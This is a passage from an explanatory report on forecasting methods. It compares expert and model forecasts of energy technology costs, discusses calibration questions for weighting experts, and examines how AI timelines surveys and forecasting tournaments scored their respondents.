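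Wind was not the only case. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple models would have predicted from the data available in various earlier years.

Some of these models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

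cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

Here r is the percentage fall, often called the experience rate, and d is the number of doublings. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* estimates r at 28% for battery packs, so four doublings would bring a pack costing $100 down to about $27. Other models used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

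The models did better than the experts. Their 90% ranges were wider and contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which often missed it. The models' medians were also closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. But *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, explains that both methods were too pessimistic about progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six. The experts were therefore both biased towards high costs and overconfident, while the models shared the bias but were not seriously overconfident.

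Meng and her colleagues warn against concluding that models are always better than experts. They had few technologies to compare, all from one sector and one decade, and some of the experts' ranges contained the true cost. Models also need past data, which may not exist for a new technology. A trend can stop when materials run short or a design nears its physical limits.

Most surveys of solar power experts took place before prices began to fall rapidly around 2010, which makes their failure to predict the fall more understandable. In *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues found that these experts expected costs to keep falling at about the long-run historical rate. At the time, they could not rule out that the sudden drop was a temporary deviation from that rate and that the experts would eventually be right, but costs in 2019 made this less plausible.

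Experts have continued to make similar errors. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. Together, the forecasts implied that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

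Experts underestimate progress on some technologies but can be too optimistic about others. Nuclear power has tended to become more expensive, yet the expert forecasts that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed were more optimistic about its cost than the past trend would suggest. Weapons programmes also tend to produce optimistic forecasts, partly because their managers are competing for money. Before correcting for bias, an analyst would need to know whether a new technology resembles these cases or ones where experts underestimated progress.

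### Why technical knowledge is not enough

An engineer may understand a technology very well and still get its future cost wrong, because the cost depends on how much people buy. In an invented example, an expert knows that a device becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and expects two doublings in the next decade, which would cut the cost by 36%. If government subsidies lead to five doublings instead, the cost will fall by 67%, and the expert's forecast will be almost twice the actual cost.

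Meng and her colleagues give a similar explanation for the errors they found. They think progress was unexpectedly fast because policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Few specialists in solar cells or turbine blades have any particular ability to predict such changes.

Researchers who design energy surveys can ask about a narrow technical quantity, such as the efficiency of a component, or about the full cost of electricity. Verdolini and colleagues point out that the full cost is more useful to policymakers, but that the people who understand the technology may not understand the economics. Kott and Perconti avoided the problem by judging only whether a military technology was ready, not whether an army adopted it, which can depend on whether a war breaks out.

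A hybrid method of elicitation is meant to supply the missing knowledge by combining the judgments of technical experts and people who understand adoption and public policy over repeated rounds. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. This would be an improvement for a group as overconfident as the energy experts. But wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, and a briefing might make forecasters less certain without helping them judge whether costs will be higher or lower.

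Another approach is to ask technical experts only about technical matters and use a model to forecast costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes 2024 work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to vary from site to site. They used the ratings to choose a likely experience rate, since simple, standardised products have tended to get cheaper faster. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, the history of these technologies was already known when the method was tested, and a wide range can achieve a high overlap without being very informative.

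### Calibration questions in technology panels

Verdolini and colleagues cite Cooke and Goossens's evidence for weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions, but caution that suitable questions are hard to find for long-term forecasts like those about energy. In their own comparison of energy studies, they reported the median of the experts' estimates, which weights each expert equally.

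Even a question about present costs can lack a clear answer. In one of these studies, from Harvard University, experts gave very different estimates of what solar power cost in 2010, partly because the cost varies from place to place. An organiser could ask a more exact question, such as the average price of solar panels sold in Germany in a given month, but a specialist in new cell materials may never have followed that price. A question about laboratory efficiency would suit the specialist better, but it would not test their understanding of markets and policy, where the worst errors arose.

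The newest technologies have the least data for calibration questions. For instance, companies have built few plants that capture carbon dioxide, so few recent costs are available. The leading specialists may also have worked on the projects that produced the data, in which case a good score would show that they had access to the figures.

Many energy forecasts are also conditional. Of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 21 asked what a technology would cost if governments spent a stated amount on research. If governments spend a different amount, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right. An organiser who wanted to score the experts on such forecasts would need to add unconditional questions, which take more of the experts' time.

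One way to avoid these problems would be to score experts' early forecasts and use the scores to weight their later ones. According to Berkeley Lab's slides, the second wind survey asked for costs in 2025 as well as in 2035 and 2050, so analysts could compare the 2025 estimates with actual costs. These questions cover almost exactly the same subject as the long-run forecasts. But there are at most three of them, one for each kind of turbine, which is far too few to separate skill from luck, especially as a rise in interest rates or steel prices could push all three costs in the same direction.

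Better weights might not have corrected the energy forecasts, because weighting cannot remove shared error, the part of the forecasting error that everyone on a panel has in common. If nine of ten experts give a 5% chance to the low cost that eventually occurs, and the tenth gives it 40%, the combined chance is 8.5% with equal weights. Giving the tenth expert 60% of the weight raises it to 26%. But if all ten experts give it 5%, the combined chance is 5% under any set of weights.

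The test would also have to identify the tenth expert in advance. Before 2010, people who expected the existing trend to continue would probably have done better on questions about recent solar prices, but they then missed the rapid fall in costs. A test might have been more useful as a check on the whole panel. If most experts' ranges had missed the answers to the calibration questions, readers would have had a reason to distrust every expert's narrow ranges for 2020 or 2030.

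Meng and her colleagues compared experts with models. They didn't compare tested experts with untested ones, so their results can't show how much either use of a test would have helped. The broader evidence on performance weights, which comes mainly from subjects other than new technology, suggests a modest benefit at best.

### Should analysts combine the experts at all?

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert surveys, discusses when it makes sense to combine experts' forecasts into one and when it does not. According to Verdolini and colleagues, he prefers to show each expert's distribution separately, so that policymakers can see how far the experts disagree.

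Averaging forecasts can hide important disagreements among experts. If nine experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 40%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes. A policymaker would want to know why the tenth expert's estimate was so much higher. Climate scientists' individual views on a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north, gave a very different impression from the usual consensus statements.

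Morgan also raises a more basic problem, which is that some subjects have no experts whose knowledge is a sound basis for prediction. Performance weights can't solve this, because they would still give the most influence to whoever scored best, even if nobody on the panel had real insight into the target question.

An article in the magazine Resources argues instead, as Roger Cooke and his colleagues long have, that a combined forecast should take account of experts' past performance. Some experts' 90% ranges contain the truth less than 10% of the time, while others' are as reliable as they claim. On this view, showing ten distributions side by side leaves the policymaker to guess which ones to trust. Verdolini and colleagues add that people faced with so much information may fall back on their own biases.

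The disagreement is partly about presentation, and a survey can give both sides much of what they want by publishing the individual forecasts, each expert's score and a combined forecast. Analysts would still have to choose how to weight the experts in the combined forecast. Verdolini and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, which found that a simple average performs quite well and is more robust than complicated methods.

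### Who answers, and how

The choice of experts and the format of a survey can change how confident the answers are, before anyone applies weights. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, combined 16 surveys in which 169 experts forecast the cost of five energy technologies in 2030. They measured each expert's uncertainty as:

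uncertainty = (90% quantile − 10% quantile) / median

Nemet and colleagues found that experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, after allowing for differences in technology, background and assumed research spending. For an expert with a median of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and an 80% range from 6 to 12 cents, that would raise the uncertainty (the width of the range divided by the median) from 0.75 to about 1.

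According to an earlier version of Nemet and colleagues' paper, the interviews had this effect mainly by lowering the best-case cost. Wind and solar power later became cheaper than most experts had expected, so the interviews probably moved the ranges in the right direction. The online surveys were also carefully designed. One on nuclear power taught experts about overconfidence, asked for the extremes before the median, and told them to imagine how the true value could fall outside their range. A skilled interviewer may still be better at making people take unlikely outcomes seriously.

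Another possible explanation is that nobody assigned the experts to a format at random, and those who agree to a long interview may already be more open to different outcomes. The evidence on solar power is also inconsistent. Among 66 experts in five surveys, those who answered in person gave lower cost estimates, but their ranges were hardly any wider.

Differences between groups of experts were smaller. In the earlier version, academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in industry, and Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans. The gap between Europeans and Americans came mostly from biofuels. Nemet and colleagues don't recommend choosing American academics to get wider ranges, since people from different backgrounds know different things.

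That variety may matter more than the size of the panel. The energy surveys that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed had between three and 163 experts, averaging 18. When experts rely on much the same information, each one after the first three or four adds little. Adding a few people who understood subsidies and finance might have improved the wind survey's accuracy more than adding a hundred more turbine engineers.

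Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) found in *Expert Status and Performance* that experts' standing among their peers is not a reliable basis for choosing a panel. Self-ratings can also introduce bias. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, cites an analysis of large German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s, in which people who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed slightly less knowledge.

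The question format also matters. Organisers can ask for quantiles, such as the cost that an expert thinks a technology has a 10% chance of falling below, or they can name a cost and ask how likely the technology is to reach it. Verdolini and colleagues report that the first format tends to produce overly narrow ranges, while the second can pull experts' answers towards the figures the organisers chose. Only 18% of the energy studies used both. An expert who is overconfident in one format might look better calibrated in the other, so calibration questions should use the same format as the forecasts they check.

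## How would an AI timelines survey test its respondents?

An AI timelines survey would probably test its respondents best by having them forecast a dozen or more figures about AI that are due for publication within a few months. The largest surveys instead count every forecast equally, or adjust only for the kinds of people who replied. One survey in 2018 included four calibration questions, and a monthly panel that began in 2025 will eventually be able to score its members on many more.

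### How answers become a date

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

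Respondents answered one of two versions, chosen at random. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that such machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Either version gives three points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a type of curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves with equal weights, a method called a linear pool. The combined curve reached 50% in 2047. Grace and colleagues describe no calibration questions.

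Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Gamma curves also eventually approach 100%, so they can't represent the view that something may never happen. Anyone scoring these forecasts should therefore use the original answers. The combined forecast, however, barely changed when Adamczewski tried curves that matched every answer exactly.

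The wording of the question mattered far more. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version and after 34 years in the fixed-years version. A separate question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds much like doing every task, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. When Adamczewski merged the tasks and occupations questions and took medians instead of averages, the 50% date was 2073.

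Weighting the respondents can't remove an effect of how the question is asked, but calibration questions could show which version to trust. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. An organiser could ask about quantities that will be known within months, give each version to a random half of the respondents, and compare the scores. With more than a thousand people in each half, chance differences between the two groups would be small. The result would still depend on what happened that year, since unusually fast progress would favour whichever version drew earlier dates.

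Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. These could serve as calibration questions, since respondents expected most of them to be feasible within ten years, but the forecasts may be hard to compare and score. Each person forecast only four tasks, so two respondents might have none in common. "Feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task within a year if it chose to, which outsiders may be unable to check.

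### Two earlier attempts

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, made such milestones easier to score by asking when each would be "achieved and made public". Their 2019 survey produced usable forecasts from 296 researchers. The fixed-years version asked about 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, so some forecasts could be checked after a year. The team planned to score the forecasts and see whether respondents' accuracy on milestones was related to their dates for human-level AI. But each respondent forecast only three milestones, and each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts. The team did not weight respondents by accuracy when combining their timelines.

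Requiring a public achievement creates a different difficulty, because a forecaster who correctly judges what AI can do could still be marked wrong if no lab attempts the task. One milestone was to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and no AI system had done so by the time the paper appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might already be possible but that no large lab had made the effort.

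Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, who later trained students on football forecasts, ran the 2018 survey with calibration questions (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They recruited people at three AI conferences, and 157 experts completed the survey. Two of the four calibration questions were whether cars that need no human help in limited areas would be available by the end of 2019, and whether cars that can drive themselves anywhere would be available by the end of 2021. A third concerned the quality of the AI company DeepMind's milestones. For the fourth, people at two of the conferences forecast whether an AI system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and people at the third forecast whether faked videos would be used to influence the coming American elections.

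Some of the answers were still unknown when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote up the results, so as a shortcut they flagged everyone who had answered 0% or 100% to any calibration question, reasoning that nobody without inside information should be certain. This flagged 41 of the 157 experts. Their median dates for advanced AI did not differ significantly from everyone else's. The width of their forecasts did differ for AI able to do 99% of human tasks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged the results inconclusive overall.

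The shortcut is a poor substitute for scoring. A respondent who gave a 0% chance of cars that could drive anywhere by 2021 was flagged, but would have had a perfect Brier score on that question. Someone who said 1% would not have been flagged, and would have scored almost the same. Respondents at one conference were asked a different fourth question, which also made the groups harder to compare. They expected advanced AI sooner and gave narrower ranges, but if they had also scored better, it could have been because their question was easier.

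### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to testing respondents because the same people answer new questions every month. It began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's experts are 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part.

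Each monthly wave has five or six questions, many of which cover several dates. In the first wave, panellists forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The 2026 question can serve as a calibration question for the other two.

For most numerical questions, panellists give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The organisers score each quantile with a penalty that depends on its level, q:

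penalty = q × (outcome − answer) if the outcome is above the answer

penalty = (1 − q) × (answer − outcome) if the outcome is below the answer

Suppose a panellist's 25% quantile for annual investment in AI is $200 billion. If the outcome is $240 billion, the penalty is 0.25 × 40, or 10. If the outcome is $160 billion, the penalty is 0.75 × 40, or 30, because the panellist gave only a 25% chance to a figure below $200 billion. This penalty rewards honest answers, as the Brier score does, and it also depends on how far off an answer was, which the classical model's calibration score does not.

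However, these quantiles don't show what panellists think about unlikely outcomes. A panellist's middle ranges could be well calibrated while their 5% and 95% quantiles were much too close together. This matters for AGI because a reader may be most interested in a small chance of a very early date.

The organisers weight the experts only to make the sample more like the people they originally set out to recruit, so nobody's weight depends on accuracy. For example, 28% of the experts in the first wave had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those on the original list. The organisers gave this group less weight, which made little difference to the forecasts.

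They also compared the AI forecasts of more and less accurate members of the public. For 832 people, they had accuracy scores from an earlier project with 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price and how warm May 2025 would be in the United States. They split these people into two equal groups by score. Of 68 forecasts about AI, half showed no significant difference between the groups. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% and more progress in 22%.

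Using only the more accurate half would have changed some of the public's forecasts, but not consistently towards faster or slower progress. Less accurate people tended to expect more from AI in areas such as drug discovery and driverless taxis, but less investment in AI, though all these relationships were weak. The organisers used the test questions, which had little to do with AI, to check whether careless answers had distorted the public's forecasts.

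### Choosing the questions

General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for weighting experts, as Colson and Cooke noted. An organiser could instead ask about past AI results, which are closer to the subject, such as what the best model scored on a certain benchmark two years ago. But this partly tests memory, and people who worked on the model would have an unfair advantage. Respondents also know how much AI has improved since then, so they are not in a forecaster's position.

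Questions about figures due to be published within months avoid most of these problems. To answer them, respondents have to judge how fast something is changing and how uncertain they are, as they do when they forecast AGI. Some answers can come within weeks if an agency has collected the data but not yet released it, as in the Great Lakes study.

Another option is to score forecasts that people made in earlier surveys. This takes none of their time, and they can't look up the answers. But it is hard to find the same people again. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey but could match only 49 to their earlier forecasts.

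Questions that ask for a number are usually better than yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will pass a test by 30 June and it passes on 7 July, the Brier score is 0.81, the same as if the model had never come close to passing. If the question asked for the model's score on 30 June instead, forecasters would get more credit for being nearly right, at least under a scoring rule like the panel's.

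The survey should close before any of the answers can appear. This is hard to guarantee with benchmarks, because a new result can come out on any day, as METR's did just before the panel's eighth wave closed. Some respondents may also have inside information. The panel lets members skip questions for this reason, which is fair but means that members answer different sets of questions. Asking for a total across several companies is safer than asking about one, since an employee will know only part of the answer.

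Questions can also overlap. In its third wave, the panel forecast how the best models would do on a set of benchmarks covering mathematics, software and abstract puzzles. These test different abilities, but a single new model could raise all the scores at once. Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a set is worth from the typical correlation, r, between a forecaster's errors on any two of its n questions:

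equivalent number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions. An organiser should therefore choose questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as construction speed, office workers' habits and regulators' decisions, even if this means leaving out some well-known benchmarks.

### Respondents who ask an AI system

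AI systems now rival the best human forecasters, so a good score may show only that the respondent consulted an AI system. Questions about general knowledge and past results are the easiest to answer this way, because an AI system with web search can find the answers in seconds. If the survey asks for a forecast of next summer's figures, the system can't look them up, but it can still produce a reasonable range.

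Whether using AI to answer the calibration questions spoils the test depends on what the organiser wants to measure. If respondents use AI in the same way for these questions and for their AGI dates, the score still reflects the method they used for both. The score is misleading if they use AI for the tedious questions about investment or taxi rides but rely on their own opinion for AGI, where they may have stronger views.

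AI assistance can also make a survey's average less accurate while making each respondent more accurate. Suppose 50 experts make independent errors of about 10 points each. Their average will typically be off by only 1.4 points, because most of the errors cancel. Now suppose each expert averages their estimate with one from the same AI system, which has a typical error of 6 points. Each expert's error falls to about 5.8 points, so their test scores improve. But the error in the group's average rises to about 3.1 points, because all the experts share the AI system's mistake. Real experts already share some of their errors, so the survey would usually lose less accuracy than this.

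A ban on consulting AI systems would be hard to enforce in an online survey. It would be easier to enforce in supervised interviews, but few surveys could afford to interview thousands of people. More practically, the organiser could collect each person's own answer first, then show everyone the same AI forecast and let them revise. Scoring both answers would show whether the person knew when to trust the AI forecast, though some respondents will still consult an AI system before giving their first answer.

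The organiser should also have several AI systems take the test on the day the survey opens. Their scores are a useful baseline, because a respondent who does no better has not shown any skill that readers couldn't get from an AI system themselves. Answers almost identical to an AI system's would be a reason to suspect copying, but not proof, because two careful forecasters may reach the same answers by extending the same trend.

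### Getting experts to take the test

AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey. It first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. The panel requires more work than that survey, and 280 of the 4,013 experts on its organisers' main recruitment lists took part, or 7%. The two groups of experts were different, so this comparison doesn't show how many people a test would put off, but making a survey longer is unlikely to increase participation.

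The median expert on the panel spent 44 minutes on each wave, including time to write explanations. At that pace, twelve calibration questions, or two waves' worth, would take about an hour and a half. The panel pays experts $2,000 a year for twelve waves, so two waves cost about $333 per person. Paying all 2,778 of AI Impacts' respondents at this rate would cost about $930,000, compared with $139,000 at $50 each. For a one-off survey, it may make more sense to test a paid random sample. This would show how overconfident the respondents were as a group, but it would not provide a weight for every respondent.

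A panel can spread the questions over several months, but people drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and third. If the less confident or less interested people leave, the remaining scores may not represent the original group. Putting some calibration questions in the first wave would at least show whether the people who left had scored differently from those who stayed.

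Anonymity is easier to preserve. The organiser has to match each person's forecasts to outcomes months later, but can store the forecasts under a code number instead of a name. Publishing the scores without names might reassure senior researchers who worry about doing badly in public. Readers could still see how the weights were distributed, but not whether a famous expert had scored well.

The panel's scoring rules reward honesty if respondents' pay rises steadily with their accuracy. If only the top few people win a large prize, a forecaster may do better by making extreme forecasts and hoping to be lucky. Small payments to everyone, based on their average score, would avoid this but might not motivate people who already earn a lot.

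### Questions that people misread

A wrong answer may show only that the respondent understood the question differently. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 196 people, about 7% of the total, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Others wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. AI Impacts could correct or remove these answers because the errors were obvious.

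Many misunderstandings are harder to detect. In its third wave, the panel forecast what share of school lessons would involve AI teaching tools, but the organisers later dropped the question because panellists had read it in opposite ways. In another wave, panellists forecast whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. Those who gave high probabilities tended to count almost any useful help, while those who gave low ones set a stricter standard. Some also thought the two-year wait before the prize can be awarded made an early date almost impossible. Two people with the same view of AI could therefore have given very different answers.

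Survey organisers can misread answers too. In the first wave, panellists considered three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert's prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the others to call it rapid, should give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it. The institute corrected its wording within weeks.

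The post also objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress, which might have influenced the answers. One of the panel's organisers replied that some people thought the slow description had already come true. When experts disagree this much about what AI can do now, a calibration question should rely on a published figure rather than anyone's impression.

Background information can also mislead people. The organisers told panellists that people were currently using generative AI in about 2% of American work hours, then asked them to forecast that share. A newer version of the source gave a figure of roughly 4%. Even a good forecaster could have missed the true answer by trusting the lower figure.

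The best protection against misread questions is to try each one on a few people first and have them explain it in their own words. The organiser should also decide which questions to drop before seeing anyone's score. With only a dozen questions, dropping one later, even for a good reason, could change who appears to be the best forecaster.

### A set of twelve questions

Suppose an organiser opens a survey for two weeks in January 2027 and wants to know the correct answers by the end of July. For each quantity below, respondents give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. They see the latest figure, its source and the exact rule for settling the answer.

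| | Quantity to forecast | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best AI score by 30 June on a new test of long software projects, on which no model yet scores above 40% | Judgment of progress in software |
| 2 | Share of household chores that the best robot completes in a set trial in June | Judgment of progress in physical work |
| 3 | Lowest price in June for running a model that reaches a stated score on a fixed test | Understanding of how fast AI gets cheaper |
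| 4 | Gap in June between the best freely downloadable model and the best model of any kind on another fixed test | Understanding of how fast abilities spread between developers |
| 5 | Combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft from January to March | Knowledge of investment plans |
| 6 | Power capacity of the largest AI data centre in operation on 30 June | Judgment of construction delays |
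| 7 | Share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, from a poll in May | Understanding of how fast workers adopt AI |
| 8 | Driverless taxi trips in California from January to March | Judgment of how companies and regulators expand a service |
| 9 | Share of physics papers posted online in May whose abstracts mention current AI methods | Understanding of how AI spreads through science |
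| 10 | American jobs in computer systems design in June | Judgment of effects on employment |
| 11 | Share of American adults who use AI for companionship every day, from a poll in May | Understanding of demand outside work |
| 12 | Reports added to a public database of AI incidents from April to June | Judgment of how often harms occur and come to light |

The organiser would have to pay for the robot trial and the polls, and might have to run some of the tests. The first question uses a test on which models' scores can still rise a lot, because forecasts for a test that models have nearly mastered would all be close to 100%.

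The quantities have different causes, but some of those causes overlap. One new model could affect the first, third and fourth, and a fall in share prices could affect the fifth and sixth. If the errors on every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the set would provide about as much information as six independent questions.

A test of twelve questions can identify serious overconfidence but can't reliably rank similar experts. If the questions were independent and the organiser flagged everyone whose 90% ranges missed at least four answers, the test would flag about 3% of perfectly calibrated experts. It would flag 93% of experts whose ranges contained the truth half the time, but only 51% of those whose ranges contained it 70% of the time. If the questions were related, the test would flag more of the calibrated experts.

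The organiser should also score a simple formula that extends each figure's recent trend and bases its ranges on past variation. Over six months, the formula might do well on most of the figures. An AI expert could then pass the test without beating the formula, much like the option traders in the early Delft studies. A respondent who beat it would show some knowledge of AI or of the people who build and use it.

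Even then, the test would not show whether a respondent can foresee a breakthrough or judge whether today's methods will lead to AGI. It also would not reveal an assumption about the 2030s that all respondents share. The two researchers with median dates of 2031 and 2065 could give the same answers to all twelve questions, because both might expect the first half of 2027 to look much like the end of 2026.

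## Have forecasters with better scores been right about AI?

The forecasters with the best general records have not been the most accurate about AI. Superforecasters have mostly expected slower progress than AI experts, and even the experts have usually underestimated it. On short-run questions about AI, people who expect advanced AI within a few years have scored about the same as people who expect it later, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's dates. Some forecasts have been too high, though, and AI does much worse on real work than on the benchmarks that most of these questions use.

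### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Over four stages of forecasting and discussion, they tried both to be accurate and to persuade one another. Eighty-nine were superforecasters and 80 were experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate change and 15 in long-run risks in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the totals for superforecasters and experts, but the experts' fields add up to 80. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a typical sample of their professions.

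Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that chance could explain the difference. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

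Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which group the participants came from. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but they were no more accurate than the trend rule.

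The two groups differed much more on AI. Language models scored higher than either group expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

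Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

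### What different weights would have done

The log score can show how much the weight given to each group would have mattered for the AI questions. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and lower scores are worse. Like the Brier score, it gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe, but it penalises them much more for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

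The table shows the probability each group gave each result, with the log score in brackets. The last column averages the two groups' probabilities.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (−2.38) | 21.4% (−1.54) | 15.4% (−1.87) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (−2.63) | 25% (−1.39) | 16.1% (−1.83) |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% (−1.60) | 43.5% (−0.83) | 31.8% (−1.15) |
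| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (−3.77) | 8.6% (−2.45) | 5.5% (−2.91) |
| Mean log score | −2.60 | −1.55 | −1.94 |

A forecaster who gave every result a 7.5% chance would have had the same mean score as the superforecasters. The equivalent figure is 21% for the experts and 14% for the blend.

In 2022 the superforecasters had better general records than the experts. An analyst who therefore gave them all the weight would have got the worst of the three scores on AI. Equal weights would have closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the superforecasters' score and the experts'. Giving the experts all the weight would have worked best on AI, but it would have made the forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture worse, and the analyst could not have told from the groups' overall accuracy which weighting to use on which topic.

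Even the best weights would have left a large error, because the experts shared most of it. All eight probabilities were below 50%, and a forecaster who gave each result a 50% chance would have scored −0.69, much better than the experts.

Four questions also provide less evidence than they seem to, because all four results came from improvements in the same kind of AI system and so are close to a single surprise. If the results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they count as one question of average difficulty, the ratio falls to about 3, which is some reason to trust the experts more on AI, but not a strong one.

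An earlier test had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the outcomes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind by the widest margin. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The Metaculus result suggests that a lack of technical training alone does not explain the errors. This test also included MATH, so it is only partly independent evidence.

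### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run dangers to trust. It divided the participants into four groups, from the least to the most accurate, and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

*The Extinction Tournament* reports that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.4%, while domain experts put it at 3%. Weighting people by their scores on the 38 questions would not have settled this disagreement, because accurate people were about as likely to give high estimates as low ones.

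*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that supports their existing opinions when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

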